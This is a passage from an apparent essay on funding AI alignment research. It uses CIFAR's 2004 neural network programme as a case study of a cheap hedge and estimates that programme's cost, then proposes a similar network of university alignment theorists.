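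Since Coefficient Giving has already paid for one large organisation, a smaller funder would probably add more by supporting ideas that Resolution's directors don't pursue. If those ideas need only a few people, the funder can broaden the range of ideas being tried for little money. If they need 20, the money will probably achieve little, but Resolution's larger effort will still be in place.

### The Canadian neural network programme

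In the early 2000s, neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, were out of favour. Geoffrey Hinton recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* that other machine learning methods had worked better on the modest amounts of data available in the 1990s. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR, 2024), a nonprofit funded mostly by governments, reports that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it in 2004 to support a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About 15 researchers from several disciplines attended a founding meeting.

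The programme reportedly cost about $10 million over ten years. CIFAR's accounts make this plausible, although they don't give a figure for each programme. CIFAR's *Convening Great Minds* (2020) puts research spending at C$15.2 million in the year to June 2018, when the institute supported 14 programmes. That is an average of C$1.1 million each, close to $1 million a year. These accounts are for later years, so they are only a rough check.

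The results Hinton lists include breakthroughs in speech recognition in 2009 and image classification in 2012, both at Toronto, and in machine translation in 2014 at Montreal. Speech groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM found that the new networks were significantly more accurate than the method that had dominated for thirty years. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another early member, later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019), the three came together at CIFAR in 2004, when Hinton founded the programme.

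However, $10 million was only part of the cost. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR)* (2017) says that CIFAR doesn't pay researchers' salaries or run laboratories. It gives researchers relatively small sums and usually brings each programme's members together two or three times a year. In 2017 it spent about C$38,000 per affiliated researcher. If each of the 15 founding participants cost a university C$150,000 a year, their salaries alone came to more than twice CIFAR's contribution. Hinton also credits Canada's main science funding council, and joint funding makes it hard to attribute results to CIFAR, according to the evaluation.

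The neural network programme is also a selected example, famous because it did so much better than most research does. Running 14 programmes for a decade at about C$10 million each would cost C$140 million, which may be a fairer price for one such success. CIFAR's president argues in *Something to celebrate* (2018) that no company would have invested in deep learning at the time. That supports the case for public or charitable money, but it doesn't help a funder pick the next success.

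CIFAR's programme worked much like a hedge against the failure of mainstream AI research, though CIFAR did not intend it as one. It helped keep a neglected approach alive until, as Hinton puts it, there was enough data and computing power for deep networks to work. Companies then expanded the work very quickly. This is good evidence that keeping people and ideas ready is valuable, and that a neglected approach does not always need a large organisation.

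Neural network researchers had some advantages that alignment theorists lack. They could measure their progress on speech and images, other people were already producing the data and computers they needed, and they had no deadline. They also inherited back-propagation, an efficient way of training networks, from the 1980s. The programme is therefore weaker evidence that a small budget could produce a new alignment theory in time.

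A funder could still copy the format. For about $1 million a year, it might bring 15–20 university theorists together several times a year and pay for visits and students, with outside reviewers deciding every five years whether to continue. The theorists would keep their posts, so the network would take fewer senior people away from other alignment work. They would have less time for alignment than ARC's full-time staff. But the network would cost less than half as much as 8 full-time theorists and would leave more people ready to expand the work if mainstream methods failed.
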